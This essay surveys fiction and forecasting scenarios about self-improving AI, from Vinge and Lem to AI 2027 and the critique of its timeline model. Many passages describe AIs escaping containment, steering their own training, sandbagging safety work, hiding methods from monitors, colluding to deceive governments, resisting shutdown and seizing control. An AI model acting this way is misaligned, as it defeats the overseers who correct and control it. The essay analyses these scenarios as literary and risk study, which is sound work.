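The hope of personal gain, like war and rivalry, can lead people to let a machine take over design. In the opening of Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), published the year before his essay on the singularity, researchers from a young human civilization, the Straumli Realm, have found an archive that has lain untouched for billions of years. They hope it will make them rich and famous.

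The archive contains instructions for building computer systems, and the researchers' automation follows them to build a network, then add and alter nodes. Translation keys in the archive make the work go smoothly. The researchers keep the network cut off from the rest of the galaxy and think this makes it safe. But each set of instructions produces the equipment that interprets the next set, and the result is a superintelligence that someone stored in the archive long ago. The researchers begin to suspect it and secretly prepare to escape, but it catches nearly all of them. One ship escapes with most of their children asleep on board. The superintelligence, which other civilizations come to call the Blight, goes on to enslave or destroy whole peoples.

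In Vinge's story, the researchers lose control long before anything harmful happens, when they run instructions whose purpose they cannot work out for themselves. They could stop at any step, but the work keeps going well. Good's people had to learn from the machine how to control it. Vinge's researchers are worse off because they also depend on the archive for instructions on how to build it.

Vinge shows a few of the Blight's thoughts before it is fully awake, and afterwards shows mainly what it does to others. It wants to spread and rule, and the narrator calls it evil.

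### Malice and indifference

Amnon Eden, of the London think tank Sapience Project, objects to stories of this kind. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) argues that popular films have turned the singularity into a version of the old golem tale, with humanity fighting an army of hostile robots. In serious accounts, he writes, the danger is that a superintelligence indifferent to people might do them great harm while pursuing an unrelated goal. He calls the idea that hostile AI would arise by itself "anthropomorphic, irrational, and hence highly implausible", because it assumes that a machine will acquire human feelings without anyone putting them there.

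His main examples are Skynet and the rulers of *The Matrix* (1999), who farm human bodies for electricity. He also complains that critics attack the plots of such films and think they have answered the researchers. But he grants that some science fiction has contributed greatly to the understanding of AI and its risks, and he names *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* as subtler films.

The objection fits *The Matrix* well, since a machine that wanted electricity would have many better ways to get it. It fits Skynet less well. Reese says that Skynet saw people as a threat, and in the second film it attacks only after its operators try to switch it off. A machine could have that motive without hatred. Eden himself mentions the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro's argument that self-preservation may be a basic drive in AI systems, though he notes that it makes several assumptions. Reese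 also warns that a Terminator feels no pity, remorse or fear, which describes indifference as well as anything in Eden's report does. The malice comes mostly from the imagery, such as the metal skeletons grinning over a field of skulls.

The objection that fictional machines act out of malice hardly applies to the older stories. Wright's machines supplant people as one species supplants another. The crab kills Cookling for metal, without any hostility toward him. Colossus does what Forbin built it to do, and is ruthless because nothing in its task rules that out. The Blight is the hardest to defend because it is malevolent. But in Vinge's story it was already malevolent in the archive before the researchers arrived, and their mistake was to give it a machine to run on.

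Dick's claws don't fit Eden's distinction. An indifferent machine kills people who are in its way or made of something it can use, and people might survive by keeping clear of it. The claws look for people, dig into their cellars and learn which disguises will get people to open the door. They do this without malice, because killing people is the task they were given. Eden is right that a machine is unlikely to become hostile by itself, but an army that wants a weapon will make it hostile on purpose, and the machine's redesigns then only have to make it better at killing.

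## Stories in which the improved machine goes its own way

Most loyal machines and most hostile ones remain concerned with people. In a third group of stories, the machine improves until human concerns no longer matter to it, and it becomes neither servant nor enemy. In its strongest form, the view is that serving people and ruling them are both human ideas of what a powerful mind would want, and that a mind which has rebuilt itself several times has no obvious reason to keep either. Gibson and Banks treat this as a side matter. The merged AI at the end of *Neuromancer* has found another of its kind to talk to, and some of Banks's AIs leave the material universe. Other writers have built whole stories on the idea that an improved machine would lose interest in people.

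### Golem XIV

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem published *Golem XIV* in 1973 and enlarged it in 1981. In the English translation, included in *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem presents it as a collection of lectures by a computer, with a foreword by Irving Creve, one of the scientists who look after the machine.

Creve begins with the Pentagon of the 1980s, which wants a single machine to plan American military, economic and political strategy. The board in charge has $19 billion to spend in its first year. Until the end of the century, engineers build each new model themselves. Then they let the federal computer network breed models as programs at night, when demand on it is low, and it produces sixty-five generations in barely a decade. Only the models that seem worth building are made into physical machines.

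To keep the machines loyal, the builders build in obedience to the President and devotion to the national interest, rather than teaching a moral code as people teach children. These drives are like the sexual urge that evolution built into people, which nobody can simply decide to get rid of. A professor named Eldon Patch warns that a computer may come to question even these built-in commands, and may find a way around one it cannot openly refuse. Officials ridicule him, and after a specially built computer of "unimpeachable morals" passes every test meant to corrupt it, the public stops worrying.

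The trouble starts in 2023, when Golem XII refuses to work with a general after estimating his IQ. It then insults three senators, and its owners take it apart. The factory rejects Golem XIII as defective. Golem XIV, asked to help with the yearly plans for nuclear attack, tells a panel of experts that it has no interest in American supremacy, and it doesn't change its position when they threaten to dismantle it. Honest Annie, a more powerful machine whose name is short for "annihilator", goes through nine months of instruction and then stops answering anyone. Another machine, Supermaster, tells a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems are nothing compared with ontological ones, and a general tries to assault it. According to Creve, the United States has spent $276 billion on "a set of luminal philosophers", luminal because they compute with light. Throughout, the Soviet Union denies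 building any such machine, and the CIA takes the lack of evidence as proof of secrecy.

After the scandal, the Pentagon lends Golem XIV and Annie to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Golem lectures to invited scholars. According to the rules for newcomers, reprinted in *Lem at Amazon* on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, usually only between a tenth and a hundredth of Golem attends a session, and nobody fully understands its structure because it has repeatedly rebuilt itself.

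In its forty-third lecture, Golem explains why it abandoned the job it was made for. It says that in animals the drive to survive came first and intelligence developed later to serve it, so intelligence can also leave that service. People had only ever met intelligence in living bodies, so they assumed that a mind must have a self that wants things, and they designed their controls to restrain that kind of self. Golem has no such self. It can imitate a personality when it talks to people, but it regards having a fixed one as a handicap that limits a mind to a narrow range of questions. It tells them, "The more Intelligence in a mind, the less person in it," and by this account a mind loses both ambition and obedience as its intelligence grows.

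This is a good argument that a mind could exist without a drive to survive or to rule, but a much weaker one that a mind will lose whatever drives its makers gave it. Golem's makers had given it several, and Golem says only that it slipped away from them. Whether a purpose can last through repeated rewriting is also a technical problem, which Lem leaves to his invented sciences. Lem says in *Lem's opinion*, a note on the same website, that he had come to believe a brain could be separated from a personality, but that he did not share Golem's view of human emotion as redundant.

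Golem also describes the levels of intelligence above its own. Lem departs here from Good, who has each machine design a better one as a matter of course. In Golem's account, a growing mind runs into zones of silence, where its old way of working fails before a new one has started, and it falls apart unless it is rebuilt from the outside. Golem got through the first zone by dividing itself in two so one half could rebuild the other, with a rescue program ready to revive it if the attempt failed. It later realized the rescue could not have worked, because the process is partly irreversible, and it concedes that it had "more luck than sense". Golem XIII, which the factory rejected, had gone deeper into the same zone and got stuck.

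No mind can find out in advance whether it is entering a tunnel or a trap. Planning the step safely would take the abilities of the level above, which a mind gains only by taking the step. Golem compares this to a club whose membership fee is always more than the candidate has on him. Even a successful crossing may be a dead end, since some of the forms a mind can take on the far side can't climb any further. Annie is one zone up, where people can't hear her, and Golem suspects she is preparing to move on. Golem has paused where it is, partly because choosing one route would mean giving up all the others. According to a reader's review, Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021), the afterword is set in 2047, and by then both machines have gone.

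### What the operating systems write in *Her*

Spike Jonze's *Her* is the clearest example on screen of AI programs writing an upgrade for AI programs, although the upgrade takes up only a couple of lines. Theodore Twombly, a lonely man who writes other people's letters for a living, falls in love with Samantha, the operating system on his computer and phone. In the screenplay, reproduced in Scrite's *Her* (2024), the operating systems have two projects.

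A group of them in Northern California first builds a new mind, an extremely intelligent version of the philosopher Alan Watts, who died in the 1970s. They base it on all his writing and everything else they know about him. Samantha introduces this Watts to Theodore in a cabin in the woods. She says that she is having feelings no words describe, and that she is unsettled by how much faster she is changing now. She then asks Theodore whether he would mind if she and Watts kept communicating "post-verbally". He listens to tones and static for a moment, then goes for a walk.

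The operating systems' second project is an upgrade for themselves. Theodore tries to call Samantha from work, and his device displays "Operating System Not Found". He runs out into the street and falls. When she calls back, she explains that she had shut down for an update that she and a group of other operating systems wrote "to move past matter as our processing platform". She had sent him an email to avoid disturbing him at work.

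Theodore then asks Samantha for the first time about her other relationships, and learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She never lies to him, but she tells him things late and mostly when he asks. When he begs her to stop, she says she can't. No engineer or official appears in these scenes to ask what the upgrade does, and the users had no say in it.

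A few days later all the operating systems leave together. Samantha compares her life with Theodore to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost endless, and she lives in those spaces. She still loves him. *Her* therefore presents a gentler version of the view than Lem does, because human concerns still matter to the machine but come too slowly to keep it from leaving. A review in The New Atlantis also attributes the separation to the different ways the two kinds of mind develop. Theodore, having lost his companion, goes up to the roof to sit with a neighbor who has lost hers. In Campbell's earlier story "The Machine", the departure is much worse for people because the machine had also been growing their food.

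### Leaving with the hardware

The machines in Greg Egan's *Crystal Nights* (2008) have better reasons to go their own way. Daniel Cliff, a billionaire, owns a single-crystal processor far faster than anything on the market, and he wants to evolve conscious AI on it before a rival does. The researcher he most wants to hire turns him down because evolution works through failure and death, and she asks what right anyone has to inflict that on purpose. He assures her that he will select for gratitude. She thinks he may find it hard to get creatures that are both clever and grateful.

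Daniel goes ahead with a more obliging assistant, Lucien. Their simulated planet, Sapphire, holds crablike creatures called Phites that can take one another's bodies apart and copy what they find. When two groups show promise, Daniel keeps a few thousand of them and erases the other ten million. He starves hundreds of millions of tribes to force the Phites toward language. When the translation software shows that the survivors are talking about grief, he abolishes death. The crystal has limited room, so he must also abolish birth. After that, he breeds their ideas instead of their bodies, using a program that Lucien names the Thought Police.

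Daniel wants the Phites to improve themselves, so the Thought Police spread the idea of altering one's own brain. The altered Phites soon speak a language that the translation software can't follow. Daniel freezes the simulation and puts a dozen extra linguists on the problem, but they make no progress in six months. The Phites had reached the change by trying thousands of small alterations on one another and noticing how each one felt, and they had written almost none of it down. Daniel settles for keeping some Phites unaltered as interpreters. He also recruits an informant, Primo, promising him a thousand worlds in return for immortality and help in a coming war, and Primo asks whether Daniel has no friends in his own world.

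The Phites want children, and Daniel has told Primo that this will take a bigger computer, which they must design. He gives them remote control of a small laboratory in his basement. Within a day they have surpassed human particle physics. The Thought Police are watching the data link in case any Phites try to copy themselves out, but the Phites instead create a tiny universe and pull the crystals and the laboratory into it. The burst of heat burns sixty percent of Daniel's body as he rides the elevator down to admire them.

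Publishers Weekly's review of *Crystal Nights and Other Stories* calls the story a critique of technologists who like the idea of enslaved creations. That fits Daniel, who lies in the hospital thinking about Primo's ingratitude. The Phites had good reason to hate him, but nothing in the story suggests that they meant to hurt him, or that most of them knew he existed. They left so that they could have families, and he was injured because he was standing nearby.

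In the *Black Mirror* episode "Plaything" (2025), the software stays among humans instead of leaving them. In 1994 Cameron Walker, a young reviewer of computer games, steals a program with no goal or score, in which small yellow creatures hatch, multiply and sing. After taking LSD, he believes he understands their song. The creatures need more computing power, and he spends the next forty years supplying it, starting with a better home computer and ending with a room full of equipment and a socket in his own skull. He also kills a man who had tortured the creatures for fun. In 2034 he lets the police arrest him so that he can hold up a drawing to a camera in the interview room. The drawing is code that gives the creatures control of the government's central computer, which they use to send a signal to every phone. People collapse. Cameron says that this will free humanity from conflict, but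 the episode ends without showing whether he is right.

### Safe or lucky

In an aside in his foreword, Creve concludes from Golem's lack of interest in power that machines like it will not take over humanity. The best-known objection to this conclusion also explains Eden's warning about indifferent machines. More energy, material and computers would help with nearly any project, but people live on these things too, or on the land and power that would supply them. A machine with no feelings about people has no reason to leave them their share. Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized this argument in 2008 by saying that such an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else.

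Jonze and Lem reply that the most advanced machines no longer need anything that people have. Samantha has moved past matter. Annie has stopped drawing electricity, because she can release nuclear energy by thinking in the right way. This would answer the objection if it were possible, but both writers had to invent new physics for it. Paula Murphy, of Dublin City University, even reads the end of *Her* as stressing the importance of matter, for people and for whatever comes after them. Without such inventions, a machine that wants to grow needs power from somewhere. Golem admits that it lives on its hosts' electricity and calls this parasitism. In "Plaything" the creatures' needs grow from one home computer to a nation's.

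Lem also has Golem argue from its character. Golem says that it has no survival instinct, and that it grants people's wishes up to the point where they would do harm, out of a good will that belongs to no one. This good will is more than indifference, but its makers can't take credit for it. The claim about survival is hard to reconcile with the rescue program that Golem carried into the zone of silence. Even without a survival instinct, a mind with a goal has to survive long enough to reach it.

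People mostly have to take Golem's word for the rest, and it has a poor record of candor. According to a second introduction to the lectures, which gives the builders' side, Golem turned itself from a machine built by others into one that built itself, and told nobody. When a congressional committee asked about this, Golem answered that Daedalus had not told King Minos about the properties of feathers and wax either. Its audience at MIT wonders whether Annie could also release energy on a large scale and far away. Golem tells them that she can, but it will speak only for itself about why she doesn't.

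Egan partly concedes the objection. His Phites do take the three crystals they need, worth about half a billion dollars each, from a basement under a tower in San Francisco. They stop there because the new universe gives them room to grow. Daniel survives because the elevator was still several floors up. In each of these stories, people are lucky that the machine's next project lies somewhere else, since nobody arranged for that.

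The luck would also have to hold more than once, because the makers of a machine that leaves will want another and are likely to try harder to keep it. When Golem XII refuses, the Pentagon builds Golem XIV, and when Golem XIV refuses too, it builds Annie. Lucien resigns at Daniel's bedside to study particle physics, and remarks that a private universe may soon cost no more than a private island. Daniel, full of painkillers, is delighted and starts to plan a universe of his own, including the workers he will need in it.

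## Scenarios written as warnings about real AI systems

Since 2017, several writers on AI risk have told stories meant to convince readers that something similar could happen soon. They mostly avoid inventing new physics, as Lem and Jonze did so that their machines could do without people. The machines in these stories run in data centers owned by companies with rivals and deadlines. Readers can therefore ask what code each AI writes, how anyone tests it, who is in charge and when they stop being in charge.

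### A Friday launch and a reviewer's request

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, opens his nonfiction book *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story, also published in the magazine Nautilus, about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team has built an AI called Prometheus that is poor at social skills and much else but extraordinary at programming AI systems. The team chose this specialty because it accepts Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and expects a machine that can improve itself to learn every other useful skill later.

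Prometheus's developers switch it on at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at designing AI but vastly faster, and by ten it has redesigned itself. The fifth version, at two in the afternoon, beats all their benchmarks, and by nightfall they have a tenth. They test how well each version performs, but these tests don't reveal what it is trying to do. They rely on isolation for safety. Prometheus has a copy of much of the web but no internet connection, and they sell films it has made rather than computer games, because a game is a program in which Prometheus might hide something.

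The team keeps control of Prometheus and uses it to take control from everyone else. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Life 3.0*, they build a media empire, grow immensely rich and reshape world politics by manipulating the news. They joined because somebody worse would otherwise build such a system first, the same reason Dick's soldiers gave for the claws. In a later chapter, Tegmark considers the danger that Prometheus might escape its makers, for instance by winning over one of them.

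Unlike the Omegas, the researcher in Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) doesn't know what he has started. He is only trying to get a paper published. He works at a company called MoogleBook on software that uses evolution to find better machine-learning programs. The software generates many variants of a program, trains each one, keeps those with the highest scores and varies them again. A few of his earlier runs scored strangely high, and a reviewer asks for larger runs to show how reliable the results are. The researcher can't see why anyone would worry, but he starts the job.

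One of the variants learns far more than he intended. Its training text includes discussions of dangerous AIs, one of them nicknamed Clippy after Microsoft's animated paper clip. The program considers that it might be Clippy, works out how Clippy would get the highest possible score, and does that. It escapes from the company's computers, copies itself, and eventually wipes out humanity.

Control fails in Branwen's story because the score is the only test of the program, and raising it is the program's only aim. *Clippy²*, a post about the story on the forum Scanalyst, notes that Branwen's world already has safety rules. An earlier accident led to an agreement called the Taipei Entente, but research continues because companies are competing.

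Branwen wanted to imagine a very fast takeoff using only effects that researchers knew from neural networks in 2022, and he published the story both with and without annotations. The effects are real, but the jump from them to a mind that can outwit everyone is very abrupt. If one search can produce such a mind, searches using slightly less compute should already have produced slightly weaker ones, and he doesn't explain what happened to them.

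### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares slow the process down in the middle part of their nonfiction book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which tells a story about an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's summary of the book, the story opens when a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable, a reasoning model that, unlike its predecessors, has a long-term memory, gets smarter the more processors it runs on, and thinks in strings of numbers instead of English.

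Before releasing Sable, Galvanic runs it overnight on all the company's processors to see whether it can solve famous math problems. The company will then use the successful work to train Sable further. Sable understands this, and chooses how it solves the problems so that the training will change it in ways it prefers. Galvanic's training code makes the changes, so Sable can influence them without writing any of its own program. The company checks the answers and uses automatic monitors to watch for signs of trouble, but it can't read the reasoning behind the answers.

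After that, people are only nominally in charge of Sable. A copy escapes the company, acquires money and helpers, and causes a pandemic, and a desperate world gives it more computers to look for cures. For most of the story, Sable avoids building a smarter version of itself because it can't be sure the new version would want the same things. It solves this problem near the end of the story, before everyone dies.

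Yudkowsky and Soares explain some of these choices on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They made Galvanic fairly careful, to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because they think that is realistic. They also tried to depict an especially slow and comprehensible path among the plausible ones. The slow pace makes the story easier to follow than Branwen's and shows that their fear doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since Sable does most of its damage without a smarter successor.

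### The loop in *AI 2027*

The most detailed of these scenarios is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material in a livelier style. They wrote the story forward from the present one period at a time, then discarded it and repeated the process. They also held about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles, and took comments from more than a hundred readers.

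In *AI 2027*, an invented American company called OpenBrain decides to build AIs that are good at AI research, so as to outrun its American rivals and a Chinese company called DeepCent. *AI 2027* measures the effect as a research speed-up. A speed-up of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress in one week with its AIs as it would in a week and a half without them. The figure includes the time that experiments take, but covers only better algorithms, to which *AI 2027* attributes about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from growth in computing power, which the AIs don't speed up. So when algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast.

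| System | When | Research speed-up | Its part in the loop | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | From early 2026 | 1.5x, later 2x | Writes code for human researchers | The safety team |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3x | Carries out experiments and produces the data that trains its own next version | The safety team |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 4x, then 10x, then 25x | Does all the coding and, by summer, most of the research | People, with Agent-2's help |
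| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50x | Runs the research and designs its successor | Mainly Agent-3 |
| Agent-5 (race ending) | November 2027 | A century passes among its copies in six months | Takes over the company's research | Agents 2 to 4, one of which is on its side |
| Safer-1 (slowdown ending) | October 2027 | 20x | Does research under close watch | People who read its reasoning |
| Safer-3 (slowdown ending) | February 2028 | 200x | Designs the first superintelligence | Safer-2 |

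The loop has two steps, which the AI Futures Project takes from existing research. In the first, the company uses far more computing power than usual on a model. It lets the model think for longer, runs many copies at once and keeps only the best results. In the second, it trains a new model to reach the same results directly, with less computing power. The new model is better than the old one, so the company can repeat both steps with it. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo in roughly this way. The method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in Go, mathematics and much programming. In the story, the models become good enough at judging less clear-cut work that the loop can improve them at almost everything.

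A second invention makes Agent-3 hard to check. Earlier models reasoned by writing notes to themselves in English, which people could read, but Agent-3 passes long lists of numbers back to itself. "AI 2027" says this could let it pass along much more information. A model that chooses among 100,000 word pieces conveys about 16.6 bits with each one, since 2 to the power of 16.6 is about 100,000, while a list of several thousand numbers might carry over a thousand times more. To the writers' knowledge, no leading company had built this into its best models. "AI 2027" says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if the AIs that first automate research still reason in fairly honest English.

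In *AI 2027*, the company OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because the copies have to wait for experiments to finish and each additional programmer contributes less.

The company's safety team tests Agent-3 in several ways. They give it the same task twice, erasing its memory in between, and look for differences. They stage situations where nobody seems to be watching. They train detectors on examples of bad behavior, and have weaker models read its output. People need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one day. It lies less as training goes on, but the team can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

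Agent-4 then learns mainly from whether it succeeds at hard tasks. It also gets some training in honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, that training rewards whatever looks honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research, gain influence and avoid being switched off. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 instead of to OpenBrain's rules.

Agent-3 finds the first clear signs of a problem with Agent-4. When it adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they do better at some safety research. Noise ought to make a model worse, so this suggests that Agent-4 has been deliberately doing the work badly. Detectors also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover at odd moments, but they have given false alarms before. The safety team asks OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4 until they know more. By this point Agent-4 also runs the company's computer security, and DeepCent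 is two months behind.

OpenBrain loses control through a series of decisions, none of which obviously gives it up. It releases some models but withholds the strongest ones because they are dangerous, uses the previous model to check the new one because people are too slow, and gives Agent-4 the security job because nobody else is as good at it. OpenBrain's staff write memos about what is happening, which nobody does in Dick's story, but people lose control of the claws there in much the same way.

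### Six votes to four

In October 2027 someone leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government forms a committee with OpenBrain's leaders to oversee the company. The story has two endings, which depend on the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. The committee votes six to four to continue in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other, so two members changing their votes would change the outcome.

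In the race ending of "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the company retrains Agent-4 a little until the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 gains control without a fight by giving excellent advice, doing favors, and keeping alarming evidence from the oversight committee. Politicians who use it for hours every day would hate to lose it. December 2027 is the last month in which people have a plausible chance of controlling their future, but they experience it as a time of wonderful new apps and a booming economy. The American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

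In the slowdown ending of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate, so that they must write to one another in English. The company also brings in dozens of outside experts, who isolate saved copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each the same detailed questions about its past work. The copies contradict one another, which reveals that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read the inside of an AI model and was hiding the method. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

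The company then builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Its aims are still wrong, but people can read its thoughts and use them to learn how to train Safer-2 properly. Safer-2 can understand Safer-3, though people can't, and Safer-3 designs Safer-4, a superintelligence. As in the race ending, trust in each model depends on the one before it, but this chain starts from a model that people could examine. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 51* presents the fork as a choice between losing control and developing a safer system.

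The second ending is less comforting in its details. The case for trusting Safer-4 rests on tests and arguments that AIs mostly wrote, and some of the staff beg for more time and don't get it. DeepCent's best AI secretly admits to Safer-4 that it doesn't care about China at all, and the two AIs negotiate a treaty and give the Chinese government a false account of it. Safer-4 answers to a committee of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, several of whom have fantasized about taking over the world, which Tegmark's Omegas actually did. AI 2027 has the committee hold a mostly fair election, but says that nobody knows how such a situation would turn out.

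### How the forecast has fared

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers about what the group was predicting. In notes to the scenario, AI Futures Project explains that the story shows something like the writers' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, said that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

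AI 2027 came with several research papers on timing, computing power and other questions. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that these turned it from a "cool story" into a contribution to a debate. So the best-known criticism was of the calculation behind its timeline. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected to nearly every part of that calculation in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*.

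The calculation begins with a measure from METR, an American organization that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete, measured in hours of skilled human work. The writers reported that this length had recently been doubling every four months. In one version of their forecast, each doubling takes ten percent less time than the one before. The doublings take 4 months, 3.6, 3.24 and so on, and this infinite series adds up to 40 months. Under this version, the AI can then complete tasks of any length.

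With a curve of this kind, the starting point matters surprisingly little. Suppose the target is tasks of about a thousand hours. An AI that can do one-hour tasks today is ten doublings away and gets there in 26 months. An AI that can do only one-minute tasks has about six more doublings to go and gets there in 33 months. If every doubling took four months, the two would need 40 and 64 months. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, when it should depend more on evidence about today's AIs, and titotal argued that neither the writers' reasons nor the data justified that shape. He also objected that the model's other version, presented as steady growth, wasn't really steady, and that a curve the group had published did not come from the model.

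Lifland had checked the critique for errors before it was published. He conceded several points, and the group pushed its median forecast back by a year and a half in July 2025 and corrected the graph in December. It kept the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that can plan and correct itself over a month needs few new skills to work for two. Lifland also called the model the "least bad" available, and said that publishing it had at least let people like titotal criticize it. titotal was mainly worried because he had seen people base decisions about their lives on the forecast. A third writer had already set the chance of accelerating growth close to zero when trying out the code. In *The practical value of flawed models*, this writer accepted much of the criticism but still thought that a flawed model was useful in practice.

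Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. Results varied a good deal across the fifteen individual predictions, with a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the 65 percent estimate because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power.

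- They had expected 85 percent by mid-2025 on a test of programming skill called SWE-bench Verified, and the best model reached 74.5.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue ran at about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion some four months later than in the story.
- The length of programming task that AIs could complete four times out of five grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their model that reached full coding automation in March 2027. Measured against the mistaken curve in the original graph, the figure was 0.66.
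- AI was speeding up research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated how much it helped at the start of 2025. A METR trial had since found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.
- The leading American companies were within about two months of one another. OpenBrain had been three to nine months ahead.

Other forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a 2025 survey whose participants also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

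Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, but they published the underlying figures and chose the less flattering average. Their written descriptions did better than their numbers, though they admit that some of the descriptions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. The good result for task length doesn't settle the argument with titotal. Three doublings take 12 months on a steady curve and just under 11 on an accelerating one, so the two look almost the same after a year. None of these results test the part of the story that frightens people, in which AIs transform their own research. That starts only in 2027, and the writers based 2025 and 2026 on existing trends.

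At 65 percent of the original pace, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo shifted this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was by then 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. They had published a clarification in January to correct misunderstandings about how their dates had moved. The story's numbers for the end of 2026 will be a harder test. They include a research speed-up of 1.9 and a leading company with yearly revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that even these would show whether the takeoff begins in 2027.

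### One path, told in detail

A warning that AI might soon improve itself out of control is hard to dispute because it is vague. A story has to say who trains the next model, on what data, and who looks at the result, so readers can object to a particular step. For example, titotal disputed the dates in *AI 2027*, and *AI 2027 Response* questioned whether Agent-4, an AI in the scenario, could learn within a month to build a successor that it could trust. *AI 2027* invited such objections, offered prizes for rival scenarios, and reported that writing out every step raised questions its writers had missed.

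In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP, Lifland explained that the more specific a prediction is, the less likely it is to come true. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a chance of about 11 percent. It feels more likely than that to a reader, because each event is presented as a fact and the next one follows naturally. *AI 2027* includes notes on its growing uncertainty, but they don't have the same effect on readers as its scenes.

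Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Sable's particular crimes hardly matter, because a superintelligence would find some way to succeed. Someone who plays chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. But then the story can't support the conclusion, since flaws in the story wouldn't affect it, and the support has to come from the rest of their book. They say they chose the setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", but how easy it was to write has nothing to do with how likely it is.

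All four scenarios follow a single machine that is well ahead of the others, perhaps because a story with many competing AIs would be much harder for the writer to keep track of. Steven Veld tried one in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind. He thought this was closer to the state of the industry at the start of 2026.

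*AI 2027* recommends neither of its two endings, as its writers said from the beginning, though the endings make the choice look like one between racing on and pausing for a few months. In July 2026 some of the writers published their own advice. They want the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, as Axios reported in *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026). Larsen said the world was on course to go through in a single year a development that should take many years, perhaps a decade.

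## Whether improvement speeds up without limit

Larsen fears a decade's development in a single year, which is modest compared with some fiction. Campbell's machines in "The Last Evolution" finish a successor in a day, and Tegmark's Prometheus reaches its fifth version in five hours. *AI 2027* goes from Agent-2 to Agent-5 in ten months. Progress is slower in other stories. Lem's Pentagon takes about forty years to reach Golem XIV, although for part of that time a computer network breeds a new generation roughly every two months. In Asimov's "The Last Question", each Universal AC spends a million years or more preparing the next.

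A fast improvement loop does not necessarily speed up. Prometheus's first redesign takes an hour, and going from its second version to its fifth takes about 80 minutes per version. Agent-3 comes about two months after Agent-2, Agent-4 about six months after that, and Agent-5 about two months later. Asimov's computers improve more slowly over time. Few writers show the steadily shrinking gaps between versions that an intelligence explosion would require, even when they say that one is happening.

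In a talk to programmers, Vinge (2005) defined a hard takeoff as a transition that takes a few days or hours, and said it sounded "tailor made for nightmares". A soft takeoff would take years, so people might have time to plan and to get on good terms with the new minds. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he added that people might not agree on when a soft takeoff had begun or ended.

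### Adding up the generations

Suppose the first generation takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The total time S is then T + rT + r²T + …. Multiplying S by r gives the same series without its first term, so S − rS = T and S = T/(1 − r). This formula works only when r is below 1, because otherwise the total grows without limit.

The table uses a first generation of 12 months.

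| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second generation | 6 months | 12 months | 14.4 months |
| Fifth generation | 3 weeks | 12 months | 25 months |
| Tenth generation | 17 hours | 12 months | 62 months |
| First ten together | Just under 24 months | 10 years | 26 years |
| All generations together | 24 months | No limit | No limit |

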